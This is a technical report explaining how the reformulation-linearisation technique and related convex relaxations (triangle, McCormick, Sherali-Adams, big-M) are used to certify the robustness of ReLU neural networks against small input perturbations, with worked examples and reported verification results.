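# The reformulation-linearisation technique in robustness certification of ReLU networks

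## Certification as a problem with quadratic constraints

Robustness certification means proving that a neural network keeps its answer when someone changes its input slightly. Proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that look unchanged to a person but that the network misclassifies. Researchers first responded with defences that they tested against known attacks, but attackers kept breaking them. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) recount in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that one team of attackers broke seven defences published at a single conference in 2018. A proof covers every attack of a stated kind, including those not yet invented.

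Producing such a proof requires bounding the minimum of a function under nonconvex constraints. The reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT), which Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams developed in operations research, is a general method for tightening such bounds. It multiplies existing constraints together and turns the products into new linear constraints. Applying it to certification therefore starts with writing out the problem's constraints in full.

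### The network, the margin and the minimum

A feed-forward ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each neuron takes the outputs x of the previous layer and computes a pre-activation z = w·x + b, which is a weighted sum plus a constant. It then outputs y = max(0, z), where the function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. After the last hidden layer, the network computes a score for each class as one more weighted sum, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

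The perturbations considered here change each coordinate of a fixed input by at most ε. If the input is an image of a handwritten digit with pixel values between 0 and 1, then ε = 0.1 allows each pixel to become up to 0.1 lighter or darker, independently of the others. The allowed inputs form a box around the original. The margin against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. Scores are linear in the outputs y of the last hidden layer, so the margin has the form c·y + c₀, where c is the difference between the two classes' rows of weights and c₀ is the difference between their constants.

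Certification then means finding the smallest margin over the box for each rival, as Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio formulate it in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*. With ten digits, this takes nine minimisations per image. If all nine minima are positive, no allowed change makes any rival win. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) reports that needing one relaxation per target class worsens the scaling problem on data with many classes.

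A lower bound γ on the minimum γ* is enough for certification if it is positive, because γ* is then positive too. Such a bound usually comes from solving a relaxation, an easier problem whose feasible set contains that of the original. Minimising over a larger set cannot raise the minimum, so the relaxation gives a lower bound. The difference γ* − γ is called the relaxation gap.

If γ is negative or zero, it does not determine whether the network is robust. Suppose the relaxation gives −0.2. The true minimum may be −0.1, in which case an adversarial example exists, or it may be 0.3, in which case the network is robust and the relaxation was too loose to prove it. Verifiers that rely on this bound alone are incomplete, whereas a complete verifier settles every query if it has enough time.

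### Why exact answers are expensive

Solving the exact problem can take a very long time because it is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Katz and colleagues claimed NP-hardness for ReLU networks in 2017, but their proof had gaps. One building block, meant to accept only inputs near 0 or 1, also accepted everything in between. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) presents NP-completeness as a textbook theorem.

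Sälzer and Lange start from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula with three terms per clause. They give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable and attach two ReLUs to it, max(0, ½ − xᵢ) and max(0, xᵢ − ½). The sum of these two ReLUs is at most ½, and it equals ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The network adds these sums over all variables and subtracts one further ReLU for each clause, whose output at a 0-or-1 assignment is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 otherwise. The network's output therefore never exceeds n/2, and it reaches n/2 for some input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

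One more step turns this into a certification problem (own calculation). Let the correct class have the constant score n/2, let the rival's score be the network's output, and take the centre of the box as the input, with ε = ½. The minimum margin is then zero if the formula is satisfiable and positive if it is not, so an algorithm that could always certify could also solve 3SAT.

The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns of the ReLUs, which grows exponentially and reaches 2¹⁰⁰ for a hundred neurons. Once every ReLU is set to on (y = z) or off (y = 0), the network becomes linear, and linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is easy for any fixed number of ReLUs.

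*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for networks of width four with a single input between 0 and 1. Approximating the minimum is also hard, because in the same class of networks it is NP-hard to distinguish a minimum of zero from a minimum of nearly m/8, where m is the number of clauses in the encoded formula.

These are all worst cases constructed to be hard, and trained networks may be much easier to certify. Results in practice from the late 2010s were mixed. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note that Katz and colleagues' solver could take several hours on one example for a network of 300 neurons, while a later mixed-integer solver handled medium-sized networks at a speed that depended heavily on how they were trained.

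### Writing the network with products

The only part of the problem that is not linear is y = max(0, z). Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang replaced it with three constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y(y − z) = 0

The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 are together equivalent to the ReLU, y = max(0, z). If all three hold, the product constraint implies that y = 0 or y = z. If y = 0, then y ≥ z gives z ≤ 0, so max(0, z) = 0 = y. If y = z, then y ≥ 0 gives z ≥ 0, so max(0, z) = z = y. Conversely, y = max(0, z) is at least 0, at least z, and always equal to one of them, so it satisfies all three constraints. For example, when z = −2, the product constraint allows y to be 0 or −2, and y ≥ 0 rules out −2. When z = 3, it allows 0 or 3, and y ≥ z rules out 0.

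It helps to name the second factor. The slack of a ReLU is s = y − z, its output minus its input. The three constraints then read y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and ys = 0: two non-negative quantities, at least one of which is zero. When the neuron is on the slack vanishes, and when it is off the output vanishes. (The mixed-integer model expresses the same choice with a 0-1 variable.)

Bounds also have a quadratic form. For l ≤ u, the statement l ≤ x ≤ u is equivalent to

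(x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0.

If x lies between the bounds l and u, the factors x − l and u − x are both non-negative, and so is their product. Conversely, if the product is non-negative and one factor were negative, the other would be zero or negative, so their sum would be negative. But the sum is u − l, which is at least zero, so both factors are non-negative and x lies between the bounds. Multiplying out (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0 gives x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

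The quadratic inequality is more complicated than the two bounds it replaces, but it limits x² directly, which they do not. This becomes useful once a relaxation treats x² as a separate variable. The inequality is also a first example of the reformulation-linearisation technique, since it is the product of two valid linear inequalities. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues identify it as such in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*.

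The whole certification problem against one rival is now to minimise c·y + c₀ over the last hidden layer's outputs, subject to

- z = w·x + b, y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 for every neuron, where x stands for the outputs of the layer before;
- (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0 for every input coordinate, and for every neuron output that has known bounds.

The objective is linear and the constraints are linear or quadratic. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) still starts from these constraints, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) writes the input box the same way.

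Of these constraints, only the equality y(y − z) = 0 makes the problem non-convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and minimising a linear function over a convex set is usually manageable. The linear constraints describe convex sets, and the quadratic bound describes an interval, which is also convex. The points (z, y) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy the equality, but their midpoint (0, ½) does not, because y(y − z) = ¼ there (own calculation).

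### Bounds on each neuron, and the triangle

Any convex relaxation must include points like (0, ½). How many it includes depends on the range of z, so verifiers first compute pre-activation bounds, a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each z over all allowed inputs. Interval arithmetic is the method that takes the least computation. The upper limit is the sum of the constant, each positive weight times the largest value of its input, and each negative weight times the smallest value of its input. For the lower limit, the largest and smallest values are swapped.

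Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first hidden layer. In deeper layers the bounds become looser, because interval arithmetic treats neurons as independent when they are not. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1 and two neurons output max(0, x) and max(0, −x), their sum is |x|, which never exceeds 1, but interval arithmetic adds the two maxima and gives an upper bound of 2 (own calculation). Solving a small relaxation for each neuron gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

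If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off for every allowed input and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is on for every allowed input and y = z. Such neurons are called stable, and they add no difficulty because both equations are linear. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and only unstable neurons make the problem difficult. The share of unstable neurons varies widely. Batten and colleagues observe that a significant portion of neurons is often stable when ε is small. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two robustly trained networks and found that, for a typical input, 20% of the hidden units switched in one and 75% in the other.

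For an unstable neuron the standard relaxation is the triangle relaxation, which Ehlers proposed in 2017. It keeps y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, drops the product, and adds a straight upper edge from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For z between −1 and 1, this bound is y ≤ (z + 1)/2, and the triangle has corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The largest error on the interval is ½, at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows any y from 0 to ½. Everything in the relaxation is linear, so it can be solved as a linear program.

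The triangle is the smallest convex set in z and y that contains the graph of the ReLU, but its weakness is that it handles one neuron at a time. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has inputs x₁ and x₂ and two neurons, y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Suppose both inputs range from −1 to 1 and the margin is 5/2 − y₁ − y₂ (the margin and the numbers that follow were calculated for this report). Raising x₂ raises one pre-activation and lowers the other by the same amount, so y₁ + y₂ never exceeds 2. The true minimum margin is therefore ½, and the network is robust. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so the triangles give y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and y₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Together, these bounds allow y₁ + y₂ to reach x₁ + 2, which is 3 at x₁ = 1. The relaxed minimum margin is −½, so the certificate fails.

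### How much the triangle loses on real networks

By 2019 there were many fast verifiers built on single-neuron relaxations. Their weak results plausibly came from shortcuts in solving the relaxed problem, so Salman and colleagues tested this by removing the shortcuts. Layer by layer, they solved linear programs to get the tightest pre-activation bounds that the triangle relaxation allows for every hidden neuron. They then solved the final program exactly for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

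The table gives some of their results on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input by a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss. The share of images on which the attack succeeds is a lower bound on the true error, and the share that a verifier fails to certify is an upper bound.

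| How the network was trained | ε | Wrong under attack | Not certified by a mixed-integer solver in one hour | Not certified by the best single-neuron relaxation | Not certified by a faster single-neuron method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against a single-neuron relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

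Solving the relaxation to optimality raised the certified share by about ten percentage points in the first two rows, but a large gap remained. In the second row, the mixed-integer solver certified 65.63% of the images and the best single-neuron relaxation 38.41%, so at least 27% of the test images were provably robust but could not be certified with the triangle relaxation (own calculation). Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest ε they could certify, using only ten images per dataset because the search required so much computation. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified distance was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which the attack succeeded. Some of that difference may be due to the attack, which does not necessarily find the nearest adversarial example.

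They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier and proved that the Lagrangian dual of the original problem, another popular approach at the time, gives the same value. The third row shows that the barrier hardly matters for a network trained against such a relaxation, because the relaxation can certify that network. For networks trained in other ways the loss is severe, and a better solver cannot recover it because it comes from the relaxation itself.

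Salman and colleagues traced part of the looseness to treating each neuron on its own interval, which discards correlations within a layer, and they pointed to methods that handle neurons jointly as one way past the barrier. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes single-neuron precision as inherently limited, and it computes joint bounds for only a small selection of neurons because computing them for all neurons takes too long. Multiplying constraints also provides joint information. In the two-neuron example, y₁ ≥ 0 and the slack condition y₂ − z₂ ≥ 0 each concern a single neuron, but their product y₁(y₂ − z₂) ≥ 0 involves both.

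## How the reformulation-linearisation technique works

A linear program cannot use the inequality y₁(y₂ − z₂) ≥ 0 directly, because the inequality contains products of variables. RLT, which is not specific to neural networks, makes such inequalities linear. Researchers first used it in the 1980s for problems in which some variables must be 0 or 1, such as whether to open a warehouse at a given site, and later extended it to continuous variables.

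### Multiply, then replace

Sherali and Liberti (2007), in *Reformulation-Linearization Methods for Global Optimization*, split the method into two steps. The reformulation step writes every known linear inequality as a nonnegative factor and multiplies these factors together. The bounds l ≤ x ≤ u give the factors x − l and u − x, and a constraint a·x ≥ b gives the factor a·x − b. The linearisation step expands each product and replaces every occurrence of xᵢxⱼ with the same lifted variable Xᵢⱼ, so xᵢ² becomes Xᵢᵢ.

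Take the inequalities x₁ ≥ 0 and 1 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Their product is x₁ − x₁² − x₁x₂ ≥ 0, and linearisation turns it into

x₁ − X₁₁ − X₁₂ ≥ 0.

This is an RLT cut, and it is linear in the original and lifted variables together.

Every RLT cut is valid. At any point that satisfies the original constraints, all the factors are non-negative, so their products are non-negative too. If each lifted variable equals the product it stands for, the cut is equivalent to the product inequality, so the point satisfies it. As Qiu and Yıldırım (2023) note in *Polyhedral Properties of RLT Relaxations of Nonconvex Quadratic Programs*, every feasible x stays feasible when paired with its own products, and the objective keeps its value. The linear program is therefore a relaxation.

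Linearisation drops the equation X₁₂ = x₁x₂. The linear program treats X₁₂ as a separate variable that can take any value the cuts permit. This is also why the constraints have to be multiplied before the products are linearised. If one replaced x₁x₂ by X₁₂ without first adding products of constraints, nothing would connect X₁₂ to x₁ and x₂, and a linear program that maximised X₁₂ would have no finite maximum.

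Linearisation loses less information when the constraints are linear equations, because multiplying an equation by a variable gives another equation. For instance, multiplying x₁ + x₂ = 1 by x₁ and replacing each product xᵢxⱼ with Xᵢⱼ gives X₁₁ + X₁₂ = x₁. If X₁₁ equals x₁², then X₁₂ = x₁ − x₁² = x₁(1 − x₁) = x₁x₂, so one correct lifted variable makes the other correct. Sherali and Liberti describe a systematic version in which the multiplied linear equations and a subset of the product equations Xᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ imply the remaining product equations. Qiu and Yıldırım add that multiplying two equations together is unnecessary, because their products with single variables already imply the result.

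Rescaling an inequality before multiplying, or adding one that already follows from the others, leaves the relaxation unchanged. *Geometry of the Reformulation-Linearization-Technique* (2025) states this for products with 0-1 variables. For example, if an inequality is the sum of two others, its product with any factor is the sum of their products with that factor, which the relaxation already includes.

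### The McCormick inequalities

The simplest use of the technique needs only the bounds of two variables. Suppose l₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ u₁ and l₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ u₂. Each variable has two bound factors, and taking one factor from each variable gives four products. Multiplying out (x₁ − l₁)(x₂ − l₂) ≥ 0 gives x₁x₂ − l₂x₁ − l₁x₂ + l₁l₂ ≥ 0. After replacing x₁x₂ and rearranging, this and the other three become

- from (x₁ − l₁)(x₂ − l₂) ≥ 0: X₁₂ ≥ l₂x₁ + l₁x₂ − l₁l₂
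- from (u₁ − x₁)(u₂ − x₂) ≥ 0: X₁₂ ≥ u₂x₁ + u₁x₂ − u₁u₂
- from (x₁ − l₁)(u₂ − x₂) ≥ 0: X₁₂ ≤ u₂x₁ + l₁x₂ − l₁u₂
- from (u₁ − x₁)(x₂ − l₂) ≥ 0: X₁₂ ≤ l₂x₁ + u₁x₂ − u₁l₂

These are the McCormick inequalities, from Garth McCormick's 1976 work. When x₁ and x₂ both range from 0 to 1, the inequalities simplify to X₁₂ ≥ 0, X₁₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1, X₁₂ ≤ x₁ and X₁₂ ≤ x₂.

How loose the inequalities are depends on where the point lies. At the centre of the unit square, x₁ = x₂ = ½, they allow X₁₂ to be anything from 0 to ½, while the true product is ¼. For general bounds, the largest error is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, (u₁ − l₁)(u₂ − l₂)/4, so halving the width of one interval halves the largest error (own calculation). There is no error on the edges of the box. If x₁ = l₁, the two inequalities that contain the factor x₁ − l₁ become X₁₂ ≥ l₁x₂ and X₁₂ ≤ l₁x₂, so X₁₂ must equal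 the true product. If a variable can only be 0 or 1, the point is always on an edge and the inequalities are exact, as *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) proves for bounds of this kind.

Multiplying the bounds of one variable with each other works the same way. If X stands for x², the squares (x − l)² and (u − x)² give X ≥ 2lx − l² and X ≥ 2ux − u², the tangents to the parabola at the two ends of the interval. The mixed product (x − l)(u − x) gives the chord between the ends, X ≤ (l + u)x − lu. This chord is the linearised form of the quadratic bound that a verifier uses for each neuron.

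The McCormick inequalities give the tightest linear relaxation of a single product over a box. Sherali (1997), in *Convex Envelopes of Multilinear Functions over a Unit Hypercube*, credits Al-Khayyal and Falk with the explicit formula for the tightest convex function below x₁x₂ on a rectangle, which is the function these inequalities describe. Like the triangle relaxation, they treat each nonlinear term separately, so they can be loose when several products share variables. *Efficient Separation of RLT Cuts for Implicit and Explicit Bilinear Terms* (2022) explains that general solvers typically apply McCormick inequalities to the products that occur in a problem, and can then tighten the result with RLT cuts from the problem's other linear constraints. If such a cut contains a product that has no lifted variable yet, the solver can replace that product with a McCormick bound instead of adding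 a variable.

### An example that all the pairwise products fail to solve

Consider maximising x₁x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. For a given sum, the product is largest when the two numbers are equal, so the maximum is ¼, at x₁ = x₂ = ½.

The relaxation maximises X₁₂ instead. The three factors, x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂, form six pairs, counting each factor paired with itself. The table lists the six resulting cuts and shows whether each holds at the point x₁ = x₂ = ½, X₁₁ = X₂₂ = 0 and X₁₂ = ½ (own calculation).

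| Factors | RLT cut | Left-hand side at the point |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₁ | X₁₁ ≥ 0 | 0 |
| x₂ and x₂ | X₂₂ ≥ 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | X₁₂ ≥ 0 | ½ |
| x₁ and 1 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − X₁₁ − X₁₂ ≥ 0 | ½ − 0 − ½ = 0 |
| x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − X₁₂ − X₂₂ ≥ 0 | ½ − ½ − 0 = 0 |
| 1 − x₁ − x₂ and itself | 1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + X₁₁ + 2X₁₂ + X₂₂ ≥ 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 0 |

The point satisfies every constraint, so the relaxation's maximum is at least ½, twice the true value. It is also at most ½, because adding the two cuts obtained by multiplying x₁ and x₂ by 1 − x₁ − x₂ gives 2X₁₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ − X₁₁ − X₂₂, and the right-hand side is at most 1.

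The McCormick inequalities alone also give ½, since adding X₁₂ ≤ x₁ and X₁₂ ≤ x₂ yields 2X₁₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The products with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 therefore do not improve the bound for this objective, but they can for others. For example, x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) is never negative on the same triangle, yet the McCormick inequalities allow x₁ = x₂ = X₁₁ = X₁₂ = ½, where its linearised form x₁ − X₁₁ − X₁₂ equals −½. Adding the single cut x₁ − X₁₁ − X₁₂ ≥ 0 raises the lower bound from −½ to 0, which is exact (own calculation).

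The error in the first problem comes from the squared terms. At the false optimum, x₁ is ½, but X₁₁, which stands for x₁², is 0 instead of ¼. The six cuts allow this, but a semidefinite condition on the lifted variables rules it out.

### The rule x² = x

Now let x₁ and x₂ be 0-1 variables in the same problem. Because x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, they cannot both be 1, so the true maximum of x₁x₂ is 0. Each variable equals its own square, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so X₁₁ can be replaced by x₁. The cut x₁ − X₁₁ − X₁₂ ≥ 0 then becomes −X₁₂ ≥ 0, and the relaxation gives the true maximum of 0. The same product did not improve the bound when the variables were continuous. Sherali and Liberti attribute the method's tightening power on 0-1 problems to this substitution.

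Sherali and Adams built a whole sequence of relaxations on it in *A Hierarchy of Relaxations between the Continuous and Convex Hull Representations* (1990), and extended it in 1994 to problems that mix 0-1 and continuous variables. For a problem with n 0-1 variables, the sequence has levels 1 to n. At level d one

1. picks d of the variables and forms a factor by taking, for each of them, either xⱼ or 1 − xⱼ, and does this for every choice of variables and every combination;
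2. multiplies every constraint of the problem, including the bounds 0 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1, by every factor;
3. replaces xⱼ² by xⱼ and then each remaining product by a lifted variable;
4. lets the original variables take any value between 0 and 1.

At level 1 the factors are xⱼ and 1 − xⱼ. At level 2 each pair of variables has four factors, which for x₁ and x₂ are x₁x₂, x₁(1 − x₂), (1 − x₁)x₂ and (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). The relaxations are nested, so a higher level never gives a weaker bound.

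A two-variable problem illustrates the levels (own calculation). The task is to maximise x₁ + x₂ over 0-1 variables with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3/2. Every 0-1 point except (1, 1) satisfies the constraint, so the true maximum is 1. A linear program without any products gives 3/2.

Level 1 multiplies the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3/2 by x₁, which gives (3/2)x₁ − x₁² − x₁x₂ ≥ 0. Replacing x₁² with x₁ and x₁x₂ with X₁₂ turns this into X₁₂ ≤ x₁/2. Multiplying by x₂ instead gives X₁₂ ≤ x₂/2, and the bounds on the variables give X₁₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1. Averaging the two upper bounds on X₁₂ and combining the result with the lower bound gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/4, so the sum is at most 4/3. The linear program reaches that value at x₁ = x₂ = 2/3 with X₁₂ = 1/3.

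Level 2 also uses the factor x₁x₂. Multiplying the constraint 3/2 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 by this factor, and using xᵢ² = xᵢ for binary variables, gives (3/2)X₁₂ − X₁₂ − X₁₂ = −X₁₂/2 ≥ 0. The bound products include X₁₂ ≥ 0, so X₁₂ = 0. The bound product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 then gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The upper bounds on x₁ + x₂ are therefore 3/2 from the linear relaxation, 4/3 from level 1 and 1 from level 2.

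Higher levels can matter even if there are no constraints besides the bounds. Consider the sum x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ at the point where all three variables are ½. The McCormick inequalities allow each lifted variable to be 0, so they allow the sum to be 0. Level 2 contains the products (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) ≥ 0 and x₁x₂x₃ ≥ 0. Their linearised forms contain the lifted variable for x₁x₂x₃ with opposite signs, so it cancels when one adds them, and what remains is

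X₁₂ + X₁₃ + X₂₃ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.

This forces the sum to be at least ½ at that point, which is the highest value any convex underestimator can take there, according to Sherali's formula for such sums. The final inequality contains products of at most two variables, although deriving it required products of three factors.

### Why the last level is exact

At level n, the relaxation describes the convex hull of the feasible 0-1 points, the smallest convex set that contains them. A linear function attains its minimum over that set at one of the 0-1 points, so the linear program returns the true minimum.

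Each level-n factor contains all n variables, so it equals 1 at one 0-1 point and 0 at the others. For two variables, x₁(1 − x₂) equals 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at the other three points. The factors sum to 1 because they are the terms in the expansion of (x₁ + (1 − x₁))(x₂ + (1 − x₂))⋯(xₙ + (1 − xₙ)). After linearisation, the factors become non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so they can serve as weights on the 0-1 points.

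The rule x² = x implies x(1 − x) = 0, so multiplying a factor by xⱼ gives the same factor if it contains xⱼ and zero if it contains 1 − xⱼ. Summing over all factors shows that xⱼ equals the total weight of the points with a 1 in position j, so x is the weighted average of the 0-1 points. The constraints exclude the infeasible points from this average. Multiplying a constraint a·x − b ≥ 0 by the factor of a point p fixes every variable in the product at its value in p, so the cut becomes (a·p − b) × weight ≥ 0. If p violates the constraint, a·p − b is negative and the weight must be zero. This happened at level 2 in the small example, where X₁₂ was the weight of the forbidden point (1, 1).

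Sherali starts from this description by weights to derive convex envelopes. Lower levels have a partial version of the property. *Linear Programming Hierarchies Collapse under Symmetry* (2025) states that, for any d variables with d ≤ k, each point of the relaxation at level k is an average of points that belong to the relaxation at level k − d and at which those d variables are 0 or 1. A low level thus treats any small group of variables correctly, but it may fail to combine the groups consistently.

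### The growth in size

Exactness at level n does not avoid NP-hardness, because that level has 2ⁿ factors. The lower levels also grow quickly. With 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and almost four million groups of four. Level 1 needs a lifted variable for each pair, and level 2 needs one for each triple as well. The number of constraints grows even faster. Level 2 has four factors per pair, or 19,800 in total, so each original constraint produces 19,800 cuts before duplicates are removed (own calculation).

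In practice, people therefore stop at level 1 or add only selected products from higher levels. Sherali and Liberti report that even level 1 has led to algorithms that clearly outperform earlier ones on many classes of 0-1 problems. Sherali co-invented the method, but the claim is plausible because the first few products provide much of the gain in the examples above.

Two other hierarchies for 0-1 problems serve the same purpose. Lovász and Schrijver multiply the constraints only by single variables and their complements, project the result back onto the original variables and repeat, so each lifted variable represents a product of at most two variables. Their procedure has linear and semidefinite versions. Lasserre uses higher products, as Sherali and Adams do, but also requires matrices of lifted variables to be positive semidefinite. *A Comparison of the Sherali-Adams, Lovász-Schrijver,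 and Lasserre Relaxations for 0–1 Programming* (Laurent, 2003) puts all three into one framework. They all reach the convex hull in n steps, and Lasserre's relaxations are the tightest. *Integrality Gaps of Linear and Semi-definite Programming Relaxations for Knapsack* (2010) shows that they are strictly tighter than those of Sherali and Adams for the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit). Lasserre's relaxations also take more computation, because semidefinite programs are harder to solve than linear ones. *A Lagrangian relaxation view of linear and semidefinite hierarchies* (2012) discusses a compromise that adds one basic semidefinite condition to the linear cuts of Sherali and Adams.

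### Continuous variables

In 1992, Sherali and Tuncbilek extended the technique to continuous variables, for problems with a polynomial objective and polynomial constraints in which every variable has a lower and an upper bound. The degree of the problem is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repetitions. For a problem of degree 3, the technique multiplies the bound factors three at a time in every possible combination, allowing repeats, and replaces each distinct product of variables with a lifted variable. A problem with 100 variables has 200 bound factors, which give 20,100 products for degree 2 and 1,353,400 for degree 3 (own calculation). Products that involve the other constraints are optional.

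The reformulation and linearisation steps are the same for continuous variables as before, but the exactness proof fails because it relies on x² = x, which a continuous variable does not satisfy. Sherali and Adams (1999), in *RLT-Based Global Optimization Algorithms for Nonconvex Polynomial Programming Problems*, a chapter of their book on the technique, state that except in special cases, the relaxations need not produce the convex hull at any level, or even in the limit. Kojima and Tunçel (2000), in *Cones of Matrices and Successive Convex Relaxations of Nonconvex Sets*, instead extend the procedure of Lovász and Schrijver to bounded sets described by quadratic inequalities. Their relaxations shrink towards the convex hull and are guaranteed to reach it only in the limit. Dey and Khajavirad (2025), in *A Second-order Cone Representable Class of Nonconvex Quadratic Programs*, extend RLT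 with second-order cone constraints, which are convex but not linear, and give a sparsity condition under which such constraints describe the convex hull.

Sherali and Tuncbilek instead made up for the missing exactness by branching. Barros-González, González-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *A note on the convergence guarantees of RLT-based algorithms for polynomial optimization*, restate their algorithm for minimisation:

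1. Solve the linear relaxation over the current box. If every lifted variable equals its product, the solution is feasible for the original problem and exact for this box.
2. Otherwise, find the variable most involved in the mismatch and split its interval at its current value. This gives two smaller boxes.
3. Build the products again with the new bounds, because the cuts depend on them.
4. Discard any box whose lower bound is no better than the best feasible value found so far, and continue with the box that has the smallest lower bound.

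The smaller the box, the less room the lifted variables have, and Sherali and Tuncbilek proved that the procedure converges to the global optimum.

In the problem of maximising x₁x₂, a single split closes the whole relaxation gap (own calculation). The relaxation's optimum had x₁ = ½ and X₁₁ = 0, so the algorithm can split x₁ at ½. In the half with x₁ ≤ ½, squaring the new factor ½ − x₁ gives ¼ − x₁ + X₁₁ ≥ 0. In the half with x₁ ≥ ½, squaring x₁ − ½ gives the same inequality. Combining it with the earlier cut X₁₂ ≤ x₁ − X₁₁ yields X₁₂ ≤ ¼ in both halves, and the feasible point (½, ½) attains that value. Larger problems are rarely this easy, because each split doubles the number of cases for one variable and many variables may need several splits.

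Barros-González and colleagues found a small gap in the original convergence argument. Sherali and Tuncbilek claimed that one can leave out all products of lower degree because those of the highest degree imply them. Let F ≥ 0 be a lower-degree product and xₜ any variable with bounds lₜ and uₜ. Summing the higher-degree cuts for (xₜ − lₜ)F ≥ 0 and (uₜ − xₜ)F ≥ 0 gives (uₜ − lₜ)F ≥ 0, and dividing by uₜ − lₜ gives F ≥ 0. The division is impossible if the two bounds are equal, as in the extreme case of minimising x³ with 1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The minimum is 1, but the degree-3 cuts reduce to one equation linking the lifted variables for x³ and x², so both can decrease without limit. Including the degree-2 products prevents this.

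If all products of the highest degree are included, the claim holds as long as at least one variable has unequal bounds. But to limit the number of products, solvers commonly multiply bound factors only for the largest combinations of variables that occur in the problem. A single fixed variable can then leave a lifted variable unbounded. Barros-González and colleagues give conditions that restore the guarantee, and they note that the oversight has not affected how the algorithms behave in practice.

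The continuous version's performance depends on how tight the relaxation is before any branching. Tuncbilek (1994), in *Polynomial and indefinite quadratic programming problems*, reports that the initial relaxation produced an optimal or nearly optimal solution for many test problems, including random ones with up to 50 variables. *An extension of an RLT-based solver to MINLP polynomial problems* (2024) describes RAPOSa, a solver built on the technique, as highly competitive with BARON, a leading commercial solver for nonconvex problems, but its developers name the exponential growth in the number of products as the method's main drawback.

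## Higher-order products and the on/off variables of a ReLU

RLT is exact at its last level when the variables are 0 or 1, but the inputs and outputs of a network are continuous. Each ReLU, however, is either on or off, and a 0-1 variable d can represent that state. Since d² = d, we can replace d² with d in the products, and the relaxation remains a linear program.

### The mixed-integer model of one neuron

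Write L and U for the pre-activation bounds of an unstable neuron, so that L < 0 < U. The model then consists of

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ U·d
- y ≤ z − L(1 − d)

where d is 0 or 1. If d = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If d = 0, the third constraint gives y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. Researchers call this a big-M formulation, after the large constants that make a constraint harmless when it should not apply. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, observe that complete verifiers of all the main types in effect use one such 0-1 variable for each unstable neuron.

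Letting d take any value between 0 and 1 turns the model into a linear program. For a given z, y is largest where its two upper limits meet, at d = (z − L)/(U − L), where it equals U(z − L)/(U − L). This is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, so the linear relaxation of the big-M model is exactly as loose as the triangle (own calculation).

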